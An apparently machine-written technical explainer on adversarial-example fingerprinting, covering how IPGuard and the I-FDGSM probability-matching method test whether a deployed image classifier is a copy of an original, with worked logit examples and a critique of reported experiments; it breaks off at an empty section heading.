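# Adversarial-Example Fingerprinting: Testing Whether a Suspect Classifier Is a Copy of the Original

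## What does it mean for a deployed classifier to be a copy?

Adversarial-example fingerprinting is a method for testing whether a classifier running behind someone else's online service is a copy of one's own. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, nearly always images in this field, into a fixed list of classes. Training a good one takes data, computing time and much trial and error, but the result is stored in a file that an insider or intruder can copy. An owner who suspects this usually cannot inspect the file behind the service and can only send it images and read the replies. But the owner can use the original classifier to alter a few images so that a copy should return a predictable answer and an unrelated classifier should not.

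The literature uses "copy" to mean at least four different things, and whether a fingerprinting test works depends on which meaning applies.

### Who can see what

The owner trained the original model and can inspect all of it: its architecture (the layout of the network), its weights (the numbers learned in training) and every intermediate result. The operator runs the suspect model and has the same full access to it. Neither can inspect the other's model. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes the problem using only these two parties. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does the same and calls this a simplification.

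Every test image passes through the operator's machines, so the operator can log it, block it or tamper with the reply. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) includes these abilities in its threat model and adds a third party whom the owner wants to convince and who can inspect neither model. The third party picks an image, a class and a probability. The owner uses the original model to alter the image until the model gives that class that probability. The third party then sends the altered image to the suspect service and compares the probability it returns for that class with the chosen one. A match does not settle the dispute, and Cao and colleagues expect the owner to then collect other evidence and perhaps file a lawsuit.

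### A classifier with three classes

A neural network that classifies images as cat, dog or fox is given a photograph of a cat. Just before its output, it computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The logits might be 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for fox. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which here gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The label is the class with the highest probability.

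The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. A targeted adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to raise the model's score for a chosen wrong class, here dog. The score may or may not rise enough to change the label.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph as taken | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | cat |
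| Altered, short of the boundary | 1.6, 1.4, 0.0 | 0.495, 0.405, 0.100 | cat |
| Altered, on the boundary | 1.5, 1.5, 0.0 | 0.450, 0.450, 0.100 | tie |
| Altered, past the boundary | 1.4, 1.8, 0.0 | 0.365, 0.545, 0.090 | dog |

To find the right alteration, the owner computes gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change each score. This requires access to the weights, called white-box access, which the owner has only for the original. A suspect service that returns all three probabilities offers gray-box access, and one that returns only the word "cat" offers label-only access. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) lists levels of access in between, such as a service that returns only its few most likely labels.

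A label-only service returns "cat" for both the unaltered photograph and the one altered short of the boundary, although the probability of dog has risen from 0.245 to 0.405. Cao and colleagues assume label-only access, so they use images that have just crossed the boundary. Sano and colleagues assume gray-box access and keep cat as the most probable class, partly because a cat image labeled "cat" gives the operator little reason to suspect a test.

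### Four meanings of "copy"

The strictest meaning is an exact copy, with the same architecture and weights as the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) treats stealing such a copy through queries as a strawman, because inputs and outputs do not determine the weights. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed such a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights. Queries can therefore at best narrow the suspect down to a family of networks with identical behaviour.

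In a looser sense, a copy is a model that computes the same input-output function, whatever its weights. Jagielski and colleagues call two models functionally equivalent if they agree on every possible input. No tester can confirm this in general. Deciding it is NP-hard even for someone who has both sets of weights, so nobody knows an efficient procedure for all cases. It is harder still with queries alone. Using the same paper's construction, a two-layer network nine neurons wide can output zero on all but about one input in 17 million, if each input feature takes 256 values, as a pixel does. Two models that differed only on those inputs would pass almost any test.

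Identical weights can also produce different outputs on different machines. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) recounts measurements by Schlögl and colleagues, who ran the image classifier ResNet-18 from a single program file on 75 machines with x86 processors. The machines fell into as many as 26 groups, with byte-identical outputs only within each group. The differences are normally tiny, but the researchers crafted inputs near the decision boundary that received different labels on different processor types. A test for exact copies therefore needs some tolerance, and an input right on the boundary is a bad choice even when the weights are unchanged.

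The third meaning covers derived copies, which an operator makes by modifying the original while keeping most of its accuracy. Fine-tuning trains the model further. Pruning removes the weights or neurons that matter least. Distillation trains a new network, perhaps with another architecture, to reproduce the original's outputs. There is no natural point at which a modified model stops being a copy, so researchers choose a cutoff. Cao and colleagues, for example, pruned in steps and counted each result as a copy until the accuracy loss exceeded 3%.

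The last case is model extraction, in which someone who never had the file queries the original and trains a new model on its answers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish attackers who want accuracy, meaning a model that does the task well, from those who want fidelity, meaning a model that also reproduces the original's mistakes. Extraction uses much the same technique as distillation, and the main difference is that the attacker has only the original's answers rather than the model itself. Godinot and colleagues regard detecting a leaked model and detecting an extracted one as fundamentally different problems, since an extracted model inherits the original's behaviour but not its weights.

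Sano and colleagues ask whether the suspect is identical to the original. They compare output probabilities, so they directly observe whether the two classifiers behave the same on the chosen images, and infer from that whether the suspect is an exact copy. IPGuard is meant to recognise exact copies and also copies derived by fine-tuning, partial retraining or pruning. Cao and colleagues mention extraction as one way to steal a model, but all the derived copies in their trials started from the original's weights.

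Everything else counts as an independent model, meaning one that somebody trained without access to the original. It may share the original's architecture and even its training data. Cao and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same architecture as their original, ResNet20, on the same public collection of small images, CIFAR-10. All 50 reached 91 to 92% accuracy, against 91% for the original, and the researchers treated them all as independent models that a test must not flag as copies. That convention seems right where the data are public, since two people who follow the same published recipe have taken nothing from each other, but it also makes testing for copies hard.

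### Why ordinary test images discriminate poorly

Counting how often a suspect agrees with the original on ordinary images is a poor test of copying, because two accurate models will agree on most images anyway. Suppose two independent models are each 92% accurate. They can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong. Each is wrong on 8% of images, so they disagree on at most 16%, even if their errors never overlap, and must agree on at least 84%.

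In practice, agreement is higher still. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data but with different random starting weights or a different order of images. The disagreement rate could in principle lie anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but they found it was close to the error rate. For pairs that shared their training data, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so models with 8% error would agree on roughly 92 to 94% of images.

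Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 medical-image classifiers for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. For one architecture on blood-cell images, the 50 models did not all give the same answer on 1.2% of the images. For another on breast ultrasound, the share was 50%. The blood-cell models started from the same pretrained network, which probably makes them more alike than models from separate owners would be, although many owners also start from the same public network.

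One might hope to fix the problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, study a measure of this kind, Cohen's kappa, applied to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

They prove that for two equally accurate classifiers, kappa equals the share of answers that one copied from the other, provided that the remaining answers are independent. In the example, two models with independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85.3%, of images. Real independent models that disagree on 8% of labels are both right or both wrong on at least 92%. Kappa is then at least 0.46, as though one model had copied almost half its answers, when it copied none. The remaining answers are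 not independent because some images are hard for every model. Lockfisch and colleagues observed that disagreement clustered on particular images, and that model after model gave the same wrong answer on some images.

Ordinary images can still help rule out an exact copy. Apart from the rounding effects above, an exact copy agrees with the original on everything, so a disagreement on an ordinary image is strong evidence against one. Godinot and colleagues show that the probability of detecting a different model with a single random image equals the rate of disagreement, here around 8%. Derived copies are harder to identify. If fine-tuning has changed 5% of a copy's answers and an independent model differs from the original on 7%, counting agreements on a modest number of images will hardly separate them. Inputs near the decision boundary are therefore of interest because, as Yang and colleagues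 stress, the boundary's exact position varies from model to model even when the training data are the same.

### Reading a trait or planting a mark

A fingerprint is a set of test inputs together with the original model's recorded answers to them. The owner collects it from a finished model, whereas watermarking, the older alternative, adds a mark during training. In one common form of watermarking, the owner adds odd images, such as abstract pictures, to the training data with labels that no other model would give them, and later checks whether the suspect returns those labels.

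Marking a classifier has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues cite a case in which 20 marked images lowered the accuracy of a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, by 0.5%, half the gap between two successive generations of a leading architecture. An owner who has already released an unmarked model cannot add a mark to the copies in circulation. Sano and colleagues add that the replies to marked images tend to look peculiar, so an operator may notice the mark and retrain the model to remove it. Yang and colleagues warn that marking may open new security holes.

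Fingerprinting does not modify the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and works on models that have already been released. However, *Copy, Right?* (2021) points out that only a watermark can embed the owner's identity in the model, whereas a fingerprint only shows that two models are similar. Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on its false alarm rate. The owner has to estimate that rate by trying the test on other models. An operator who studies the incoming queries may also detect the test by spotting images that lie unusually close to the decision boundary.

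### What a fingerprint has to do

Cao and colleagues describe a fingerprinting method as two functions. *Extract* takes the original and returns the fingerprint. *Verify* takes the fingerprint and the suspect, and returns 1 for a copy and 0 otherwise. In IPGuard, *Verify* computes the matching rate, which is the share of fingerprint inputs to which the suspect gives the original's label, and returns 1 if that rate reaches a threshold.

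A fingerprinting method should have five properties. Fidelity means that the method does not lower the original's accuracy, which holds automatically if the method doesn't retrain it. Effectiveness means that *Verify* returns 1 for an exact copy, and robustness means that it also returns 1 for derived copies. Uniqueness means that *Verify* returns 0 for every independent model. For Cao and colleagues, efficiency means making fingerprints with little computing time, which matters if the owner updates the model often or works on a small device. Godinot and colleagues also count queries, because thousands of them could disrupt the service or alert the operator.

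Robustness and uniqueness are defined as all-or-nothing properties, but experiments measure them as shares. Robustness is the share of derived copies that the test recognises, and uniqueness is the share of independent models that it clears. An independent model that the test declares a copy is a false positive. Both shares depend on which models the experimenters collected. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues had 15 derived copies and 80 independent models, so a perfect uniqueness score would mean that the test cleared all 80, but it could still declare another independent model a copy.

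Yang and colleagues set a stricter standard, at least in principle. Each input in the fingerprint should keep its label on every derived copy and receive a different label from every independent model. IPGuard requires only that the set as a whole fall on the correct side of the threshold, so a few inputs can get unexpected labels without changing the result.

### The test as a randomised decision

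Godinot and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form by borrowing from property testing, a branch of computer science about deciding whether a huge object has some property after looking at a small part of it. Write h for the original, h′ for the suspect and T for the tester, a procedure that may choose its queries at random and returns 1 for "copy". The requirement is:

- if h = h′, then T returns 1 with probability above 2/3;
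- if h ≠ h′, then T returns 0 with probability above 2/3.

The figure of 2/3 is a convention. If a tester draws fresh random queries each time, the owner can run it repeatedly and take the majority verdict, and the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The probability refers to the tester's own random choices with the two models held fixed, so it doesn't mean that the test clears two thirds of all independent models. Repetition doesn't help when the fingerprint is fixed and the suspect always gives the same reply to the same image, because a false positive would recur on every run.

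Taken literally, the condition for h ≠ h′ is too strong, because the tester would have to clear a suspect that differs from the original on one input in 17 million after only a handful of queries. The standard definition, given in Goldreich's *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, avoids this by requiring the tester to reject only functions that are "far" from having the property, meaning that they differ from every function that has it on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The number of queries needed depends on ε. If the tester sends random images and declares a copy only when all the answers agree, 14 queries are enough to detect a model that disagrees on 8% of images with probability above 2/3, while a model that disagrees on 0.1% takes about 1,100. An exact copy always passes if its outputs are reproducible, so the tester can err only by declaring a different model a copy.

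Derived copies fit the scheme badly. A pruned model is not equal to the original, so under the formal condition the tester should clear it, but robustness requires the tester to flag it. Tolerant testing, a variant Goldreich describes, accepts functions close to the target and rejects distant ones, which is closer to what an owner wants. But it works only if copies are closer to the original than independent models are. Godinot and colleagues checked this on ModelReuse, a public collection of copied and unrelated models, by measuring how often each suspect's answer differed from the original's on images that the original gets wrong. The two groups overlapped heavily. Some models with a common origin were further apart than some unrelated models, so no threshold on that distance would sort them all correctly.

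## How does IPGuard turn points near the decision boundary into a fingerprint?

IPGuard is the founding method of this line of work. Cao, Jia and Gong released it in 2019 and published it at the security conference AsiaCCS in 2021, and researchers were still using it as a baseline in 2026. IPGuard creates images that each lie a short way past the original classifier's decision boundary, instead of searching ordinary images for ones that happen to distinguish between models.

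The useful images lie near the decision boundary but not exactly on it. Even a slight modification to the model can change the label of an image on the boundary, so a derived copy would often label it differently from the original. An image deep inside the region of one class tends to get the same label from unrelated models too, so it does less to distinguish a copy from them.

To find images near the decision boundary, Cao and colleagues define a loss, a number that is zero for a suitable image and positive for any other, and alter an image in small steps until its loss reaches zero. Drawing random images and keeping those on which the top two classes nearly tie would take far too long, because the boundary makes up a negligible share of all possible images.

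### Extract, step by step

*Extract* begins with an image that the original assigns to some class i. The owner can take it from the training data or fill it with random noise. The owner then picks a different class j as the target, either at random or by taking the class with the lowest logit, which Cao and colleagues call the least-likely label. The goal is an image that the original labels j, with i as the runner-up and a logit gap of at least k between them. The loss is

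loss(x) = ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max Z_t − Z_i)

Here Z_i and Z_j are the logits of the two classes, the maximum is over all other classes t, and ReLU again turns negative values into zero. The left-hand term, the gap term, is zero when the logit of j exceeds that of i by at least k. The right-hand term, the runner-up term, is zero when no third class has a higher logit than i. Without this term, the image could end up near the boundary between j and some third class.

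With the same three-class classifier, a search might start from a cat photograph, with dog as the target and k = 2. Partway through, the altered photograph might have logits of 4 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 3 for fox. The gap term is then 4 − 4.5 + 2 = 1.5 and the runner-up term is ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, so the loss is 1.5. The original already labels the image "dog", but the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by only 0.5, which is less than k, so the search continues.

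| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Gap term | Runner-up term | Loss | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.5, 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.547 |
| 2.8, 5.0, 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.802 |
| 3.6, 5.6, 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.827 |

In the middle row, dog leads cat by 2.2, which is enough, but cat has dropped below fox, so the loss cannot reach zero until cat is back in second place. If both terms are positive, cat's logit cancels out of the sum and leaves fox − dog + k, so the next alterations lower fox's logit and raise dog's.

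The owner chooses each alteration by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and passing it to Adam, a standard optimiser that sets each pixel's step from running averages of past gradients. The search ends when the loss reaches zero or after 1,000 steps. In the trials, it always ended before the limit.

This stopping rule saves time and also helps keep the image close to the boundary. The loss formula alone doesn't, because the loss is also zero for images far inside the dog region, provided cat is still second. The image stays close because the search starts on the cat side, moves in small steps and ends at the first image that qualifies.

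The owner repeats the search with new starting images and classes to cover many parts of the boundary, and records the label the original classifier gives each resulting image. Cao and colleagues used 100 images and saw negligible improvement with larger sets of up to 10,000.

*Verify* takes much less work. The owner sends the 100 images to the suspect service and compares the returned labels with the recorded ones. If 71 match, the matching rate is 0.71.

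### A small alteration can produce a confident label

The parameter k is a gap between logits, and softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio between probabilities:

p_j / p_i = e^(Z_j − Z_i)

A finished image therefore has a ratio of at least e^k. For k = 2 this minimum is about 7.4, as in the last row of the table, where dog has a probability of 0.827 and cat 0.112. For k = 10 it is about 22,000, and the original gives the target class almost all the probability.

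Such an image can still be near the boundary, because k doesn't directly measure how far the pixels have moved. The distance past the boundary is roughly the logit gap divided by how fast the gap grows as the image changes. If the gap grows by 20 for each unit of straight-line distance, an image with k = 10 lies half a unit past the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1, so half a unit spread evenly across them changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels.

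Real networks can be steep enough for this. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) could give ImageNet photographs any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes it by one brightness level. They also found that along the straight line from an image to its altered version, the target label's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve. A small move past the boundary can therefore take the label from a near tie to near certainty.

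A larger k makes a match more likely for every suspect. Derived copies match more often because the boundary has to shift further to change an image's label, and independent models do because the image has moved further towards the target class. Cao and colleagues found that the matching rate rises faster for derived copies at small k and for independent models at large k, so the best value lies in between, and they found it by trial. Yang and colleagues later objected that such heuristics lack a theoretical basis and may produce images whose labels change too easily or are shared by too many models.

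On ImageNet, IPGuard's overall score surprisingly had not started to fall even at k = 200, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 10^87. Images with a ratio that large can be near the decision boundary only in pixel distance.

### Three older recipes for the same job

By 2019, an owner could have implemented *Extract* with any of several established methods for making targeted adversarial examples. Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard with three of these methods.

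The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The iterative version repeats this with much smaller steps. Cao and colleagues set the step to 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value, and stopped as soon as they had an adversarial example.

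Carlini and Wagner's method is much closer to IPGuard. Starting from an image x, it searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max Z_t(x′) − Z_j(x′), −κ)

where j is the target class and t runs over all the others. The parameter κ has the same role as k, since the right-hand part stops falling once j leads every other class by κ. An image with zero IPGuard loss meets that condition too, because j leads i by at least k and i is at least level with the rest. What IPGuard leaves out is the penalty on ‖x′ − x‖², the squared distance from the starting image. Carlini and Wagner wanted alterations that a person would not notice, whereas a fingerprint only has to get the right labels.

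### The suspects

Cao and colleagues used three original classifiers. The first was the ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 from the previous section. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they trained a wider network, WRN-22-4, which reached 75% accuracy. For ImageNet, they downloaded a ResNet50, also with 75% accuracy.

They made derived copies from each original in six ways:

- fine-tuning the last layer only;
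- fine-tuning all layers;
- resetting the last layer to fresh starting weights and training that layer only;
- resetting the last layer and then training all layers;
- removing the smallest weights and retraining;
- removing whole filters, the groups of weights that respond to one visual pattern, and retraining.

The first four gave one model each. For the two kinds of pruning, the researchers removed weights in steps of 10% and filters in steps of 1/16, and kept every version up to the accuracy cutoff of 3%. In total, this produced 15 derived copies for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet. Eleven of the 15 CIFAR-10 copies are pruned versions of one network, so the sample is less varied than it looks. The fine-tuned and retrained copies were also made with the original's training data, which an operator who stole only the model file might not have.

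CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each had 80 independent models. Of each 80, 50 shared the original's architecture, and the rest were ten LeNet-5 networks (a small, old design), ten VGG16 networks and ten random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The forests are easy cases, with only 40 to 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15 to 16% on CIFAR-100. The researchers included them only to show that IPGuard can tell a forest from a neural network.

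For ImageNet, the independent models were ten networks that other people had trained, all with different architectures from the original. Cao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models with the same architecture, so the ImageNet trial omits the kind of independent model that is probably hardest to tell apart from a copy.

### The matching rates

The table gives the matching rates on CIFAR-10 for each group of suspects, with the number of models in brackets.

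| Suspect models | Single-step | Iterative | Carlini–Wagner | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (2) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.90–0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last layer reset (2) | 0.87–0.90 | 0.66–0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10–40% of weights removed (4) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.70–0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/16 to 3/16 of filters removed (3) | 0.78–0.87 | 0.37–0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4/16 to 7/16 of filters removed (4) | 0.74–0.82 | 0.09–0.18 | 0.70–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
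| Independent, ResNet20 (50) | up to 0.66 | up to 0.01 | up to 0.07 | up to 0.09 |
| Independent, VGG16 (10) | up to 0.78 | up to 0.01 | 0.00 | up to 0.01 |
| Independent, LeNet-5 (10) | up to 0.49 | up to 0.03 | up to 0.03 | up to 0.03 |
| Independent, random forest (10) | up to 0.09 | up to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With IPGuard, the lowest derived copy scored 0.71 and the highest independent model scored 0.09. Any threshold above 0.09 and up to 0.71 would have sorted all 95 suspects correctly. The gap was wider on the other collections, where the corresponding scores were 0.99 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and 0.90 and 0.01 on ImageNet.

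The independent models score below the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give, probably because the alteration relies on details of the original's boundary and most other models still give the image its starting class. Accidental matches are even rarer when the target is the least-likely label. Using this target and starting from training images gave the best scores for both IPGuard and the Carlini–Wagner method. Cao and colleagues speculated that the boundary between an image and its least-likely class is more specific to each model.

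Of the methods used to derive copies on CIFAR-10, only removing filters had much effect on IPGuard's matching rate. As the share of filters removed rose from 3/16 to 7/16, the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.71, with each further sixteenth causing a larger drop. The series ends at 7/16 because of the accuracy cutoff. The last copy was still 88% accurate, and an operator willing to accept a somewhat worse classifier could have kept pruning, which might have lowered the matching rate further.

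### Why the gradient-sign methods did worse

The two gradient-sign methods failed in opposite ways. With single-step images, one independent VGG16 scored 0.78, while the lowest derived copy scored 0.74, so no threshold could separate copies from independent models. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the step's fixed size, which often carries an image far past the boundary. Images that stayed in their original class may also have contributed, because most independent models will give them that class too. In Carlini and Wagner's own trials, the single-step method reached the chosen class for only about half of the targets on CIFAR-10, and for 1% in the worst case.

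The iterative images stop immediately past the boundary, roughly as IPGuard's would with k = 0. Almost no independent model gives them the target label, but many derived copies don't either. The copy with 7/16 of its filters removed matched on only 9 of 100 images, and the highest-scoring independent model matched on 3. A threshold could still have separated these copies from the independent models, but with a margin of 0.06 it might easily fail on other suspects. IPGuard's margin was 0.62 and the Carlini–Wagner method's was 0.63.

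The last two came out level, which makes sense because their conditions on the logits are so similar. Their equal results also suggest that minimising the alteration adds little to a fingerprint. On CIFAR-100, the average alteration had a length of 0.64 with the Carlini–Wagner method and 1.29 with IPGuard, or about three and six brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. The extra noise had no noticeable effect on the matching rates, but it might matter if the operator inspects incoming images.

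### Running time

IPGuard's advantage over the Carlini–Wagner method is speed. The table gives the seconds that Cao and colleagues needed to make 100 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Iterative | 11.2 | 15.6 | 47.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20,006 | 30,645 | 121,956 |
| IPGuard | 37.8 | 249.9 | 7,634 |

On ImageNet, IPGuard takes about two hours and the Carlini–Wagner method about 34. The paper describes IPGuard as faster by orders of magnitude, which is true for the two CIFAR collections, where it is about 530 and 120 times as fast, but on ImageNet it is 16 times as fast.

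Most of the difference comes from the constant c in the Carlini–Wagner formula, which sets the balance between keeping the alteration small and making it succeed. The best value of c varies from image to image. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values for each image and ran Adam for 10,000 steps with each value, a total of 200,000 steps. IPGuard takes at most 1,000.

The exact ratios are less reliable. Carlini and Wagner warn that running times can mislead, since their program can process hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which makes it 10 to 100 times faster. They also report that no image took longer than a few minutes. Cao and colleagues used the same published code but needed about 20 minutes per ImageNet image.

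IPGuard's own running times are also a little puzzling. Cao and colleagues write that most images need only "several iterations", but if one step takes about as long as the whole single-step method, the times work out to around 8 steps per image on CIFAR-10, 54 on CIFAR-100 and 660 on ImageNet. Larger values of k may account for the increase, because a wider logit gap takes more steps to reach.

### Limits of the trial

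The most important weakness is how the researchers chose k. For each method and each collection, they tried a range of settings and reported the matching rates for the one with the best ARUC, a score that combines robustness and uniqueness over all thresholds. But they computed ARUC on the same suspects whose matching rates they reported, so the 0.71 and the 0.09 come from a k that they picked knowing which models were copies. A real owner has to fix k beforehand, using other models.

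The comparison between methods is still reasonably fair, because all of them got the same treatment. Tuning alone also seems unlikely to produce a margin of 0.62. But because of the tuning, we should expect smaller margins on new suspects, and later results were much worse. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested IPGuard on 240 other models. For one CIFAR-10 network, a randomly chosen derived copy outscored a randomly chosen independent model with a probability of only 0.675, though the copies included harder kinds than those tested in 2021.

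Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard only with other adversarial examples and random noise. They did not test ordinary photographs that the original classifier mislabels, which Godinot and colleagues later found to work about as well as the leading fingerprints.

The suspects included no extracted or distilled models. A model trained on the original's outputs may match its labels on ordinary images without matching its decision boundary in the unusual regions where IPGuard places its images.

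The trial also did not include an operator who tries to defeat the test. In random smoothing, the service adds noise to its inputs and combines the answers. *FBI* (2022), a later fingerprinting paper, observes that this leaves the boundaries IPGuard relies on "crumpled". Cao and colleagues expect an arms race, which they think may last until stealing a classifier and evading detection costs more than training a new one.

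Finally, IPGuard uses only labels. If the original gives a fingerprint image a probability of 0.827 for dog, a suspect that outputs "dog" counts as a full match whether its own probability is 0.55 or 0.99. Some services also return probabilities, but Cao and colleagues left using them to future work.

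## How can exact output probabilities serve as the reference?

Sano and colleagues use the probabilities that IPGuard ignores. If the owner alters a cat photograph until the original classifier gives "dog" a target probability of 0.30, while "cat" remains the most probable class, an exact copy should also return 0.30 for "dog".

An accidental match is unlikely when there are many classes. On ImageNet, the probability left over from the correct class is split among 999 wrong classes, so each gets about 0.001 or less on average. If the alteration has no effect on an unrelated model, that model will usually return a probability about this small for the chosen class.

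### Why one gradient is not enough

The method builds on the iterative gradient-sign attack from the previous section. One step of the targeted version is

x_next = Clip(x − α · sign(∇C(x, j)))

where j is the target class, α is the step size and C(x, j) is the loss for class j. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_j, which falls as the probability of class j rises. Clip pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from where it started.

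The loss keeps falling until p_j reaches 1, so the search does not settle at 0.30. When Sano and colleagues ran it on an ImageNet photograph, the probability of the target class quickly rose to nearly 1 and that of the correct class collapsed. Stopping the search early would give only rough control, because a fixed-size step can overshoot the target probability.

Their replacement is the iterative fast dual gradient sign method, or I-FDGSM, which adds a gradient for the correct class i:

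x_next = Clip(x − α · sign(β_i ∇C(x, i) + β_j ∇C(x, j)))

The weights β_i and β_j set how strongly each step favours the two classes. With cross-entropy as the loss, we can work out what the weighted sum does to the logits before the sign function is applied. It pushes the logit of class k in proportion to

β_k − (β_i + β_j) · p_k

where β_k is zero for every class other than i and j. The table applies this to the classifier with three classes, with cat as the correct class and dog as the target.

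| Weights (cat, dog) | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Push on the logits (cat, dog, fox) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.665, +0.755, −0.090 |
| 1, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.33, +0.51, −0.18 |
| 2, 1 | 0.550, 0.400, 0.050 | +0.35, −0.20, −0.15 |
| 7, 3 | 0.700, 0.300, 0.000 | 0, 0, 0 |

The plain method amounts to putting no weight on cat, so its push disappears only when dog reaches a probability of 1. With weights of 7 on cat and 3 on dog, the push disappears when their probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. In general, it disappears when the two classes split the whole probability in proportion to their weights, leaving none for the others. This probably explains why the two probabilities in the experiments added up to nearly 1, which Sano and colleagues found interesting but did not derive. This split also makes the correct class the most likely whenever the target probability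 is below 0.5. The algorithm never checks this, but the targets in the experiments went no higher than 0.40.

### The search, line by line

The search doesn't follow these pushes exactly, because the sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and Clip limits how far each pixel value can move. Fixed weights of 7 and 3 may therefore miss the intended probabilities, so I-FDGSM adjusts the weights during the search. Both weights start at 1, the step size α starts at 0.001, and ε is 0.05.

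1. Take one step with the formula above and record the original's probabilities for the new image.
2. After every fifth step, average the target class's probability over the last five steps.
3. If the average is more than 0.5% below the target, add 1 to the weight of the wrong class. Otherwise, add 1 to the weight of the correct class.
4. If the average is within 0.5% of the target on either side, halve the step size.
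5. Stop when the step size falls below 10⁻¹⁰ and keep the current image. If that hasn't happened, go back to the first line, for up to 1,000 steps in all.

For a target of 0.30, the tolerance band runs from 0.2985 to 0.3015. An average of 0.27 adds 1 to dog's weight, and an average of 0.33 adds 1 to cat's weight. An average of 0.300 adds 1 to cat's weight too, but it also halves the step size, so the drift away from dog keeps shrinking.

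Averaging over five steps makes sense because fixed-size steps tend to bounce back and forth around the target. Raising a weight by 1 gives finer control as the weights grow, since only their ratio affects the direction of a step. For example, going from weights of 1 and 1 to 1 and 2 moves the balance point for dog from 0.50 to 0.67, but going from 70 and 30 to 70 and 31 moves it only from 0.300 to 0.307.

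The step size has to halve 24 times to fall below 10⁻¹⁰, so even a search that starts inside the band takes at least 120 steps. The search might never settle for some images, and Sano and colleagues do not report how many searches reached the limit of 1,000 steps. In their demonstrations, the target class's probability converged close to the chosen values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

### What the probability error measures

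To compare the suspect's answer with the target, Sano and colleagues compute the probability error:

error = |target probability − suspect's output| / target probability

With a target of 0.30, an output of 0.299 gives an error of 0.001/0.30, or about 0.003. An output of 0.002 gives 0.298/0.30, or about 0.99.

An error near 1 usually means only that the alteration had no effect on the suspect, so the second result doesn't show that the suspect is "99% different" from the original. The suspect gave "dog" almost no probability, as it would for most cat photographs. A network of a completely different design would produce the same error as one that closely resembles the original but doesn't react to this alteration. Even an exact copy can produce it if the image is degraded before the copy receives it. In a follow-up study, JPEG compression alone raised the average error for identical models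 to about 0.97.

The error can also exceed 1. If the target is 0.30 and the suspect returns 0.90, the error is 2. An output of 0.60 gives an error of 1, even though the alteration clearly had a strong effect. The owner should therefore look at the raw outputs as well as the error.

Dividing by the target also makes the test stricter for small targets. A gap of 0.01 gives an error of 0.1 when the target is 0.10 but only 0.025 when it is 0.40. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, rounding alone can add up to 0.05 to the error in the first case and 0.0125 in the second.

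### The identity experiments

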